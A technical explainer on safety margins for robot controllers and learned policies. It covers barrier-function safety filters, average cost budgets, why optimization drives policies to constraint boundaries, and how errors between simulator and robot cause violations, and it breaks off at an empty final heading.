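# Safety margins on real robots when policies operate at the edge of their constraints

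## Constraints, margins and model error on a robot

A safety margin on a robot is the distance its controller keeps between planned behavior and a limit the robot must not cross. It may be centimetres between a gripper and a table, or newtons between a push and the force that would bruise a person. Engineers write these limits as mathematical constraints, then design or train a controller that keeps the robot within them. Both rely on a model, which is a set of equations or a simulator that predicts how the robot moves when it receives a command. No model matches the robot exactly, and a robot can tolerate the mismatch if it stays well inside its limits but not if it operates right at one. Controllers that maximize speed or reward tend to operate at a limit because performance is usually highest there.

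### A robot braking in front of a wall

A wheeled robot drives at v = 1 m/s toward a wall. In its model, the brakes slow it at a = 2 m/s², so it needs v²/2a = 0.25 m to stop. The fastest approach that is still safe in the model is to hold full speed until the wall is 0.25 m away and then brake as hard as possible. The robot then stops just as its bumper reaches the wall, which leaves no margin. Braking at 0.30 m instead would leave a margin of 5 cm.

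The same terms apply to larger robots. The state x is the list of numbers describing the robot at one moment (here the distance d to the wall and the speed v). A policy is the rule that turns a state into a command. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training policies in simulators, defines a policy as a map from states to probabilities over actions, so the same state can produce different commands at different times.

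A constraint is a requirement of the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h measures how much room is left before the limit. For the wall, h is d. A humanoid has many constraints. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, write one for each joint's velocity (the limit minus the current velocity) and one for each monitored pair of body parts (their distance minus a prescribed clearance). The states where h(x) = 0 form the constraint boundary. The safety margin is the distance between planned behavior and that boundary, measured in the constraint's own units, such as metres, radians per second or newton-metres. A violation is a measured state, force or torque outside its limit, whether or not it causes harm. For example, a joint that turns slightly too fast for one control cycle violates its velocity constraint.

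A robot can satisfy a constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. At 10 cm from the wall and moving toward it at 1 m/s, the robot satisfies d ≥ 0 but cannot brake hard enough to avoid a collision. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that meets the limits, from a safe set, which contains only states from which some sequence of commands keeps the robot within the limits indefinitely. They compute the largest safe set for a model car on a race track and find that it shrinks inward from the track edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn away.

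For the braking robot the safe set has a formula. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, treat exactly this kind of system, in which the controller sets a limited acceleration and must keep the position below a bound. They subtract the minimum stopping distance from the remaining distance:

h(x) = d − v²/2a, for a robot moving toward the wall.

At 1 m/s and 0.25 m, h equals zero, so the robot is on the boundary of its safe set even though its bumper is 25 cm from the nearest obstacle. Under full braking, the two terms of h shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. Its value when braking starts is therefore the robot's clearance when it stops, which is 0 m for braking at 0.25 m and 0.05 m for braking at 0.30 m. These figures assume that the brakes deliver 2 m/s².

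### Limits at every instant and budgets on average

The wall imposes a limit that must hold at every instant. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from trial and error, works with a weaker requirement. Its standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Each step yields a reward and also a cost, which is zero or positive and stands for something undesirable such as a collision. The learning algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

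C(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ B,

where E is the average over many runs and B is a budget that the designer chooses. (As and colleagues also discount later costs, so that a cost far in the future weighs less.)

A positive budget permits some violations by design. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, each step beyond the limit costs 1, and the budget is 10. A policy that exceeds the limit for ten steps in every run meets the budget, and so does one that stays within the limit for 99 runs and violates it at every step of the hundredth. If the cost is 1 per collision with the wall and the budget is 0.01, the CMDP allows an average of one crash per hundred approaches. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the budget controls expected cumulative cost and "does not imply that each executed action is safe". It proposes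 converting the remaining budget into a threshold on the cost of each action while the robot runs.

Either form of constraint can be appropriate. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) assigns the cumulative form to quantities that add up, such as energy consumption, and the step-by-step form to accidents and damage. Even its step-by-step form limits the expected cost given the current state, so a limit above zero still allows an occasional bad outcome. Only a limit of exactly zero rules this out, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are practically always zero. Readers told that a policy "satisfies its safety constraint" need to know which form was used, because a robot can stay within a limit on average cost and still hit a wall.

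### The safety filter and the barrier condition

A safety filter can enforce a limit at every instant by correcting the policy's commands before they reach the motors, leaving the policy itself unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe three parts: a monitor that checks whether the proposed command preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the robot in the safe set, and a rule for intervening. The simplest rule hands control to the fallback only when the robot reaches the boundary of the safe set. Under this rule, the braking robot drives at full speed until 0.25 m and then brakes fully, with zero margin as before. The rule restricts the policy as little as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that the switching can make the robot's motion erratic when the policy keeps commanding motion toward the boundary.

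Control barrier functions (CBFs) give a smoother rule. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the general theory. The idea is to limit how fast h may fall, and to make that limit stricter as h gets smaller. In its most common form the condition is

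dh/dt ≥ −λh,

with a constant λ > 0 that has units of one over time. Far from the boundary h is large and the robot may approach quickly. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h may no longer fall at all. If a robot starts with h ≥ 0 and every command satisfies the condition, h can decay at most like e^(−λt) and never becomes negative. A function h counts as a CBF only if some available command satisfies the condition at every state in the safe set. This is why the plain distance d fails for a robot that controls its acceleration: at d = 0 with any forward speed, no finite braking force helps.

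The filter then looks for the command u closest to the policy's own command that still meets the condition:

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −λh.

For most robot models dh/dt depends linearly on u, so the constraints are linear. Because the objective is quadratic, the problem is a quadratic program (QP), which a computer can solve within one control cycle. If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged.

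Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, work through a simple case of an object that moves along a line and whose velocity can be set directly. Its ordinary controller commands a velocity of −0.5x, which would carry it through a wall at 1 m. The safe limit is 3 m, so h = x − 3, and the barrier constant is 3 per second. The QP reduces to choosing the larger of two velocities, −0.5x and −3(x − 3). At a starting position of 10 m, the ordinary command is larger, so the filter leaves it unchanged and the object moves toward the wall at 5 m/s. The two velocities are equal at x = 3.6 m, where both are −1.8 m/s. After that point the filter sets the velocity, and the remaining distance to the limit decays exponentially toward zero.

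Real motors produce forces, so the braking robot is closer to practice. With h = d − v²/2a and the acceleration u as the command, the condition works out to

u ≤ a(λh/v − 1).

With λ = 10 per second and a policy that commands a constant 1 m/s (u_policy = 0), the filter leaves the command alone as long as h ≥ 0.1 m, which means down to 0.35 m from the wall. Below that distance it starts to brake, lightly at first and 10 cm earlier than the switching rule would. If the robot reached 0.30 m still moving at 1 m/s, the filter would require 1 m/s² of braking, and at 0.25 m it would require the full 2 m/s².

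Those 10 cm are not a margin, because the filter lets h shrink toward zero as long as the policy keeps pushing forward. The robot creeps up to the wall until it has no clearance left. The same is true of Moon and colleagues' object at its 3 m limit. The constant λ sets how early and how gently the filter intervenes, but it does not reserve any clearance.

Computers issue commands in steps, so many papers use a discrete version of the condition:

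h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Here γ is the largest fraction of h that the robot may use up in one step. After k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value, so it cannot be negative if the start was safe. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves this in one line by this recursion. According to *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a smaller γ keeps the state further from the boundary. That is true at any given moment of an approach, but h still tends to zero if the policy keeps pushing toward the boundary. A continuous-time constant of λ = 10 per second, at 50 commands per second, corresponds to γ = 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 0.18.

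In the discrete version, the optimization is generally no longer a convex QP, as Wang and colleagues note, so it is harder to solve quickly. The guarantee also covers only the instants at which the computer samples the state, so behavior between samples needs a separate argument.

### Model error

Every guarantee so far applies to the model. The filter computes dh/dt, or the next value of h, from equations for the robot's motion. If those equations are inaccurate, the filter enforces the condition on a motion that the robot does not carry out. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, define model error as the difference between the state the robot reaches after one step and the state the model predicted for that command. They express this error in the units of the constraint by measuring how far the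 observed h falls below its predicted value. If the model predicts h = 0.10 m for the braking robot after the next step and the sensors then measure 0.08 m, the shortfall is 2 cm. An error that shifts the robot sideways, parallel to the wall, leaves h unchanged and causes no shortfall. The shortfall can be measured only after the command has been sent, too late to change it.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modeling errors can push a robot out of its safe set. By their theorem, the barrier condition also drives the state back toward the set afterwards. This helps when a car has drifted over a lane marking, but does little for a robot that has already hit a wall.

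Muraccioli and colleagues compared constraint violations in simulation and on a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. They started with a policy trained by a method that randomly ends some training episodes when the policy breaks a constraint. On the real robot, this policy alone produced 10.04 violations per second. Adding a barrier-function filter cut the rate by 92 percent, to 0.80 per second. In simulation, where the model error was close to zero, the filtered robot had no violations. Muraccioli and colleagues attribute the remaining violations on hardware to a bounded error in the predicted acceleration. Under their guarantee, this error can push the robot only a limited distance outside the safe set.

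These errors have four main sources. A simulator can have the wrong mass, friction or motor strength, so a policy trained in it learns a braking distance that is wrong for the real robot. The motors can fail to carry out the commanded motion exactly, and the difference is called the tracking error. Latency, the time between an event and the robot's physical response, means the robot acts on a situation that has already changed. When the robot touches something, the friction, stiffness and exact moment of contact are uncertain, so the forces can differ sharply from the prediction.

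The routes can also combine. The H1 has no force sensors in its feet, so its controller estimates outside forces from joint and inertial measurements, and the estimate lags behind sudden changes. Muraccioli and colleagues think the lag when a foot strikes the ground probably contributed to the remaining joint-velocity violations.

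## Why optimization brings policies to the boundary and errors then cause violations

Optimization tends to use up a robot's safety margin, because the robot could go faster by using any room left in front of a wall. It also tends to select policies that perform better in simulation than on the real robot.

### The price of margin

Suppose the braking robot drives through a doorway 0.25 m from the wall. It has to stop before the wall, and its designer wants it to pass the doorway as fast as possible. With a required margin m and braking of a = 2 m/s², the problem is

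maximize v, subject to 0.25 − v²/2a ≥ m.

The highest speed that meets the constraint is √(2a(0.25 − m)). This is 1 m/s without a margin, 0.98 m/s with a margin of 1 cm and 0.89 m/s with 5 cm. A robot that passes the doorway more slowly could go faster without violating the constraint, so its speed is not optimal. At the optimum, the constraint holds with equality, and relaxing it would improve performance. Engineers call such a constraint active.

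A Lagrange multiplier μ measures the size of that improvement. It joins the objective and the constraint in one expression,

L = v + μ(0.25 − v²/2a − m).

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives μ = a/v. The multiplier μ is the speed lost per unit of margin. At 1 m/s, μ is 2 per second, so each centimetre of margin reduces speed by about 2 cm/s. This rate is exact only for small changes. A 5 cm margin reduces speed by 10.6 cm/s, slightly more than the 10 cm/s calculated from μ.

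The same argument applies to larger problems. *CPC* (Foehn and Scaramuzza, 2020), a method for planning the fastest flight of a four-rotor drone, writes the general form as minimizing a cost subject to equality and inequality constraints. In well-behaved problems of this kind, the multiplier of each inequality times its unused room must equal zero at the optimum. If the multiplier is positive, meaning that loosening the constraint slightly would lower the cost, the optimum leaves no margin beyond what the designer wrote into the constraint. A boundary-seeking policy is one that ends up at or very near a constraint boundary for this reason.

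In a constrained Markov decision process, the boundary is a cost budget B. If incurring more cost would increase reward, the best policy in the simulator uses the whole budget. The policy then exceeds the budget on a real robot if costs there are even slightly higher than in simulation.

### Full thrust, then full braking

Limits on the motors become active in the same way. Foehn and Scaramuzza begin with a point mass that starts at rest, must stop at a target a distance D away, and can accelerate or brake at no more than a fixed limit a. The fastest motion accelerates at the limit for half of the time and brakes at the limit for the other half, taking 2√(D/a) in total. With D = 2 m and a = 2 m/s², the mass accelerates for one second, reaches 2 m/s at the halfway point and brakes for one second.

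Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from optimal control theory, explains why. At each instant, the optimal command maximizes the immediate reward plus the value of the change in state that the command produces. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde et al., 2021) applies the principle to problems like those in reinforcement learning. If the reward does not depend on the command u, and u enters the equations of motion linearly, the only part of the sum that depends on u is p·u, where p is the value of a little extra push at that moment. With u limited to values between −1 and 1, p·u is largest at u = 1 when p is positive and at u = −1 when p is negative. An intermediate command can be optimal only while p is zero. For the point mass, p changes sign once, so the command switches once, from full thrust to full braking, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control.

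Such a plan leaves no spare force (control authority) to correct a disturbance. If the brakes deliver 1.9 m/s² instead of 2, the mass needs 1.053 m to stop from 2 m/s and overshoots its target by 5.3 cm. A controller that detects the problem halfway through braking cannot prevent the overshoot, because it is already braking as hard as it can. A plan that assumes only 1.8 m/s² of braking would still work with the weakened brakes, though it would reach only 1.95 m/s and take 2.05 seconds, about 2.7 percent longer.

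Foehn and Scaramuzza write that time-optimal drone trajectories "cannot be tracked robustly" and treat them as an upper bound on performance, and planners for real racing drones hold some thrust back. A drone also turns by varying thrust between its rotors, so it has little left for corrections when all four run near their maximum. Similarly, a robot joint controller that demands more than its actuator can supply follows the commanded motion less accurately, according to *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026). The controller can also develop windup, where it keeps accumulating a correction that the motor cannot deliver.

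Pham and Pham (2017), in *Time-Optimal Path Tracking via Reachability Analysis*, measured this effect on a simulated six-joint arm that had to follow a fixed path as fast as its torque limits allowed, starting with a joint-position error of 0.1 radians. Under a standard controller that followed the time-optimal trajectory, the error grew to 0.49 radians. It also reached 0.49 radians under a second controller, which could adjust the arm's progress along the path, because partway through no progress command respected the torque limits. Pham and Pham's own controller computed in advance which speeds would leave a workable command for any error within a given bound. Its error never exceeded the initial 0.1 radians, and the motion took 1.021 seconds instead of 1.017. The arm slowed down mainly where it was already decelerating. The result covers one path and one starting error in simulation, so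 the delay may not be as small elsewhere.

Learned policies also favor extreme commands. Seyde and colleagues used four learning algorithms to train policies on simulated tasks such as walking, running and spinning an object. Policies that could choose only the minimum or maximum command generally performed about as well as ordinary policies, which could choose any command within the limits. Many of the ordinary policies had also converged on extreme commands, especially when controlling the simulated bodies named Finger, Walker and Quadruped.

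*Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) describes how training can push a policy's commands past their limits. Many algorithms draw each command at random around a mean that the policy outputs. A command beyond the limit has the same effect as one at the limit. If commands at the limit keep earning high rewards, training pushes the mean toward the limit and even well beyond it.

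Running a motor at full power is dangerous when the robot needs all of that power to stay safe, but it does not by itself violate a safety constraint. On the boundary of the braking robot's safe set, where d = v²/2a, only full braking keeps the robot from hitting the wall, so any shortfall in braking causes a violation.

### How often errors cause violations

Let e be the difference between the robot's real clearance at its closest approach and the clearance its model predicted. If the robot plans a margin m, it violates the constraint whenever e < −m. Suppose e follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability of a violation in one approach is then

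p = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Over N independent approaches, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table gives the results for the braking robot with σ = 2 cm.

| Planned margin | Violation in one approach | At least one in 100 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm (no margin) | 50% | practically 100% |
| 2 cm (1σ) | 16% | practically 100% |
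| 4 cm (2σ) | 2.3% | 90% |
| 6 cm (3σ) | 0.13% | 13% |
| 8 cm (4σ) | 0.003% | 0.3% |

Without a margin, half of all approaches end in a violation. A more accurate model reduces σ, which makes these violations shallower but no less frequent. A margin of two standard deviations prevents a violation in most single approaches, but the probability of at least one violation in 100 approaches is still 90 percent. Keeping that probability below 1 percent requires a margin of about 3.7 standard deviations for 100 approaches and about 4.8 for 10,000. These last two figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, and in practice large errors are often more common than a normal distribution predicts.

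Even a small shortfall in stopping distance can matter. If the robot is braking at 2 m/s² and has 2 cm less room than it needs, it hits the wall at 0.28 m/s, more than a quarter of its original speed.

Correlated errors concentrate violations in fewer robots. Suppose a miscalibrated sensor gives each robot its own fixed error, with the same σ across a large fleet. With a margin of 2σ, 2.3 percent of the robots violate the constraint on every approach and the rest never do. If the errors were instead independent between approaches, 90 percent of the robots would have at least one violation in 100 approaches. The fleet averages 2.3 violations per 100 approaches in both cases. If half of the error variance is fixed for each robot and the other half varies independently between approaches, about 38 percent of the robots have at least one violation in 100 approaches. When errors are correlated,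 100 approaches without a violation by one robot are therefore weak evidence about the next robot.

A biased error, one with a nonzero mean, uses up margin on every approach. Brakes that are 7 percent weaker than the model assumes add about 2 cm to every stop from 1 m/s, so a 4 cm margin protects only as well as a 2 cm margin would without the bias. With σ = 2 cm, the probability of a violation rises from 2.3 to about 16 percent per approach, and at least one violation in 100 independent approaches becomes almost certain.

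### The optimizer's curse

Choosing a policy can itself create such a bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. This happens because picking the highest estimate favors options that were overestimated as well as options that are good.

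Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let option i have the highest estimate Vᵢ and option j the highest true value wⱼ. Then

Vᵢ − wᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − wⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − wⱼ.

The first step holds because no true value exceeds wⱼ, and the second because no estimate exceeds Vᵢ. The last difference averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased and the truly best option does not depend on them. The average overestimate of the chosen option therefore cannot be negative.

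The average overestimate for the best-looking option grows with the number of options. For equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors, Smith and Winkler found that it is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100. Suppose a designer tests 100 braking policies in a simulator, and all of them would really stop 3 cm from the wall. The simulator's errors in estimating their clearances are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The best-looking policy appears to stop about 8 cm from the wall on average, but it really stops at 3 cm.

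Requiring a margin does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose all 100 policies have zero true clearance, and the designer accepts the one with the most simulated clearance only if that clearance is at least 4 cm, which is two standard deviations of the simulation error. The probability that at least one policy passes is 1 − (1 − 0.023)^100, or 90 percent. The same calculation applies to 100 approaches by one robot, but here the 100 chances of a large error arise before the robot has moved.

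Equally good options are an extreme case, because only error separates them. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The average overestimate was then 0.54 standard deviations, a figure they corrected from 0.22 after finding an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007). At a spacing of three standard deviations, it falls to 0.07. The curse is also weaker when the options share errors. If the simulator overstates every policy's clearance by the same 2 cm, all the estimates are wrong but the ranking is unaffected. Similar policies probably share much of their simulation error, so the figure of 2.5 standard deviations illustrates the curse but doesn't predict its size for a trained robot. However, training compares far more than 100 policies, which tends to increase the overestimate.

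Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation of the option's value, so that noisy estimates count for less. A designer who knew that the 100 braking policies were equally good would ignore the differences between their scores.

### Simulation optimization bias

Robotics researchers had long suspected a similar effect in simulators. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "reality gap" to Koos and colleagues, who hypothesized in 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on effects that the simulator reproduces poorly. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) turned the effect into a quantity that a training algorithm can use. It built on earlier work in optimization, including a 1989 proof by Hobbs and Hepenstal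 that linear programs with errors in their objectives give overly optimistic results on average.

They describe a simulator by its physical parameters ξ, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and draw these at random. J(θ, ξ) is the expected total reward of the policy with parameters θ in the simulator ξ. Training uses n simulators and maximizes the average reward across them,

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)].

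The simulation optimization bias is

b = E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0.

The first term is the average score of the policy that looks best in the n training simulators. The second is the best average score a single policy can reach across the whole range of simulators. The first cannot be smaller, because each set of n simulators gets a policy tailored to it. As n grows, a policy can gain less from the quirks of a few simulators, and the bias shrinks on average.

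Computing the bias exactly would require the best policy for an unlimited number of simulators. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate the optimality gap, which is how much reward a candidate policy gives up compared with the best possible one. Their algorithm works in four steps:

1. It trains a candidate policy on a random set of simulators.
2. It draws several new sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
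3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy in the simulators on which that reference policy trained, with identical starting states and noise, and records the difference in reward.
4. It resamples these differences to calculate an upper confidence bound on their average. If the bound exceeds a chosen threshold, the algorithm repeats the process with more simulators.

The reference policies have an advantage in their own simulators, so the estimated gap is larger than the true one on average. Muratore and colleagues show that this average excess equals the simulation optimization bias. Since the true gap is never negative, the bias is at most the expected estimate, and a small estimated gap implies a small bias.

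The experiments used two laboratory machines: a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its center, and a cart that moves to keep a pole upright. Each policy had 40 trials on the real machine for the ball task and 10 for the pole task. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Policies trained on randomized simulators transferred in most cases without further training.

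These trials show that good simulated performance can disappear on hardware, but not how much of the loss came from selection. If the simulator had the wrong friction, a policy chosen without any optimization might also have failed on hardware, and Muratore and colleagues suggest friction as a possible cause of the failures with the ball. For the pole, they suspect wear in a plastic gear that the simulator did not model. They measured success at balancing, not violations of a safety constraint.

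The estimate assumes that the real machine lies within the range of simulators used for training, which nobody can guarantee. Adding more simulators that all omit gear wear would reduce the bias as defined, but they would all still be wrong about the gear. The method also needs near-optimal reference policies, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not reliably find.

Selection can bias estimates of safety as well as reward. Among policies that meet a constraint in the simulator, the fastest may include some that meet it only because the simulator overstates their clearance. Optimizing for speed does not filter these policies out, because they satisfy the constraint in the simulator.

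### When a policy stays away from the boundary

A constraint is active only if relaxing it would improve the objective. Suppose the designer of the braking robot also counts energy use and maximizes v − 0.625v² instead of v. The best speed at the doorway is then 0.8 m/s, which leaves 9 cm of clearance. This is an interior optimum, so keeping the margin doesn't reduce the score, and going faster would. But the clearance is a side effect of the weights. If the designer doubles the reward for speed without changing the energy cost, the best speed without the wall would be 1.6 m/s, so the constraint becomes active again and limits the robot to 1 m/s.

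Penalties on commands can have a similar effect on the motors. In Seyde and colleagues' analysis, a penalty proportional to the square of the command generally makes intermediate commands optimal. With a penalty of u², the quantity to maximize is p·u − u², which is largest at u = p/2 if that value is within the limits. Consistent with this analysis, the policies they trained with such a penalty on a cart-pole task used extreme commands to swing the pole up and commands near zero to balance it. Seyde and colleagues also found that action penalties can hinder exploration during training, so a larger penalty may produce a worse policy.

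Smooth motion also leaves some motor force unused. Foehn and Scaramuzza note that trajectories built from smooth polynomials typically reach a thrust limit only at isolated moments, which makes them slower than time-optimal trajectories. Penalizing a policy for abrupt changes in command similarly leaves the robot more force to correct errors. But the penalty does not reserve any distance from the wall, since a robot can brake smoothly and still plan to stop with its bumper touching the wall.

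Designers can also penalize departures from a safe path directly. Howe, Bockman and colleagues (2022) did this for a simulated race car in *The Edge of Disaster*. Their controller repeatedly planned a short stretch ahead, minimizing a weighted sum of the time to complete it, the distance from the centerline, and changes in speed and steering. They explain that a larger weight on distance from the centerline keeps the car nearer the middle of the track but slows it down. Tuning one version of the controller by hand cut its lap time on one track from 98.95 to 89.52 seconds, and none of their controllers recorded a safety infraction. Optimizing for speed therefore need not cause violations, at least in a simulator and with an objective that still penalizes leaving the centerline.

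Randomized training can also create clearance. If the simulated brakes decelerate the robot at between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s² and the policy must stop in time in every simulator, a robot moving at 1 m/s has to start braking 27.8 cm from the wall. With real brakes of 2 m/s², it stops with 2.8 cm to spare. But the policy is still exactly at the boundary in the simulator with the weakest brakes, and if the real brakes deliver only 1.7 m/s², the robot needs 29.4 cm and hits the wall. The clearance therefore depends on how far the designer extends the range, for example by including deliberately pessimistic simulators. A policy trained to maximize average reward may leave even less clearance, because the reward from higher speed in most simulators can outweigh collisions in a few.

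## Mismatch between simulator and robot

In its simulator, the braking robot slows at 2 m/s². If worn brake pads or a heavier load reduce the real deceleration to 1.6 m/s², the robot needs 31.25 cm to stop from 1 m/s instead of 25 cm. If the policy starts braking 25 cm from the wall, the robot hits it at 0.45 m/s. These collisions don't appear in the training data, because every simulated run used the 2 m/s² figure.

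The usual precaution is domain randomization, which means training a policy in many randomized simulators, as Muratore and colleagues did. This often helps policies work on hardware, but it does not by itself keep them within a safety budget.

### How an average can hide a violation

Designers who combine domain randomization with a CMDP usually limit the average cost across all the simulators. Suppose braking strength varies evenly between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s², a collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.1. The fastest policy within that budget starts braking 27.2 cm from the wall and collides in the tenth of simulators with the weakest brakes, those below 1.84 m/s². Its cost is 1 in those simulators and 0 in the rest, which averages to exactly 0.1. A real robot whose brakes deliver 1.82 m/s², which is within the training range, would hit the wall on every approach, and its cost would be ten times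 the budget.

Widening the range does not necessarily help. With brakes between 1.6 and 2.4 m/s², the fastest policy would allow collisions when the brakes are weaker than 1.68 m/s². It would start braking 29.8 cm from the wall, so a robot with 1.6 m/s² brakes would still hit it. Similarly, when As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated race car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the trained policies still exceeded their cost budget in the test simulator.

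A policy can also exceed its budget when there is nothing to average over. As and colleagues construct an example in which all the simulators are identical and slightly wrong. The policy makes one choice, between actions A and B. The system then moves either to a state that yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that yields neither. If the error is 0.01, the probabilities of reaching the costly state are:

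| Action | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the budget in this example is 50.49. Action A earns more reward and has a simulated cost of exactly 50.49, so training selects it. But its real cost is 51.48, and only action B would have stayed within the budget.

### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues prove a limit on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

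C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + γL/(1 − γ) · D(π).

C_real is the policy's expected total cost on the robot, with later costs discounted. C_sim is the same quantity averaged over the randomized simulators, and training keeps it within the budget.

D is the average distance between the next state in simulation and the next state on the robot, given the same state and command. The average is over the states the policy visits and the commands it gives in simulation. When outcomes are random, the proof uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move for their distribution to match the real one.

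L is the most the expected future cost on the robot can change when its state shifts by one unit. If the simulator is wrong by a distance D at one step, the future cost can be wrong by at most L·D. The same can happen at every later step. Discounting weights these errors by γ, γ², γ³ and so on, and the weights sum to γ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and an average distance of 0.01, the added cost is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99. If the budget is 10, the simulated cost must be at most 9.01 for the bound to guarantee safety on the robot. The added cost is 0.09 with γ = 0.9, but 9.99 with γ = 0.999, which is nearly the whole budget. The same small error at each step adds more when γ is higher because costs further in the future count for more.

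The bound can be exact, as in the example with actions A and B. The costly state and the free state lie one unit apart and differ by 100 in future cost, so L is 100. The simulators are wrong only at the first step, which makes up 1 percent of the discounted total, so D is 1 percent of 0.01, or 0.0001. The added cost is then 99 × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.99, which equals the difference between 51.48 and 50.49.

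On a real robot, L is hard to know, and it can be very large near a constraint boundary. If the braking robot's clearance errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm, losing one centimetre of clearance raises the probability of a collision by 19 percentage points when the robot planned no margin, but by only 0.5 points when it planned 6 cm. L must be at least as large as the steepest rate of increase, which is about 20 per metre here. If nothing about the approach were random, an arbitrarily small change in clearance could change the cost from 0 to 1, and the finite L that As and colleagues assume would not exist.

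### Disagreement between simulators as a cost

The last term of the bound contains the real robot's behavior, which training in simulation cannot measure. SPiDR replaces it with a quantity that simulators can supply, namely how much their predictions differ from each other. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a batch of random simulators and runs the policy in each, as in ordinary domain randomization.
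2. At every step, it also applies the same command from the same state in n further simulators and records the n next states.
3. It computes the variance of each state variable across the n predictions and adds these variances together. The sum is the disagreement v.
4. It records c + λv as the cost of the step, where c is the ordinary cost and λ is a weight.
5. A standard CMDP algorithm then maximizes reward while keeping this larger cost within the original budget.

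For the braking robot, the simulators' predictions are identical while it coasts and differ most when it brakes hard. After 0.1 s of full braking, simulators with brakes between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s² give speeds that span 4 cm/s. At half strength the span is 2 cm/s, so the variance is a quarter as large. Stopping takes twice as many steps at half strength, so the total variance penalty is half as large. The penalty therefore favors gentle braking, starting about 50 cm from the wall. This also leaves braking force in reserve, so if the real brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s² at full strength, the robot can still stop in time by braking harder than planned.

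As and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated cart-pole system, where disagreement generally grew with the size of the command. For nonzero commands, it peaked when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push can determine which way it falls.

The ensemble can be small, but with n = 1 the variance is zero and the penalty disappears. On three simulated walking and running tasks, As and colleagues tried values of n from 1 to 128, and costs stayed within the budget on all three whenever n was at least 8. Up to n = 32, training took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization.

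The weight λ is harder to choose. The guarantee holds only if λv is at least as large as the worst possible error term at every state and command. As and colleagues prove that a suitable λ achieves this approximately if the real robot's next states are distributed much like those of the randomized simulators taken together. Their result includes a term for the remaining mismatch, and this term does not shrink as n grows. Because the constants are unknown in practice, As and colleagues recommend a simpler procedure. The designer measures the typical size of v during training and picks a range of weights for which λv is about as large as the cost. The first policy on the robot uses the largest weight, and later ones use smaller weights until the measured cost is close to the budget.

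Only the first deployment in this procedure relies entirely on simulation, and it is unsafe if the first penalty weight is too small. Later steps improve performance by moving the policy back toward its budget, which uses up margin the penalty created. If the robot wears or its load changes afterwards, the final weight may be too small.

### The race car and the quadruped

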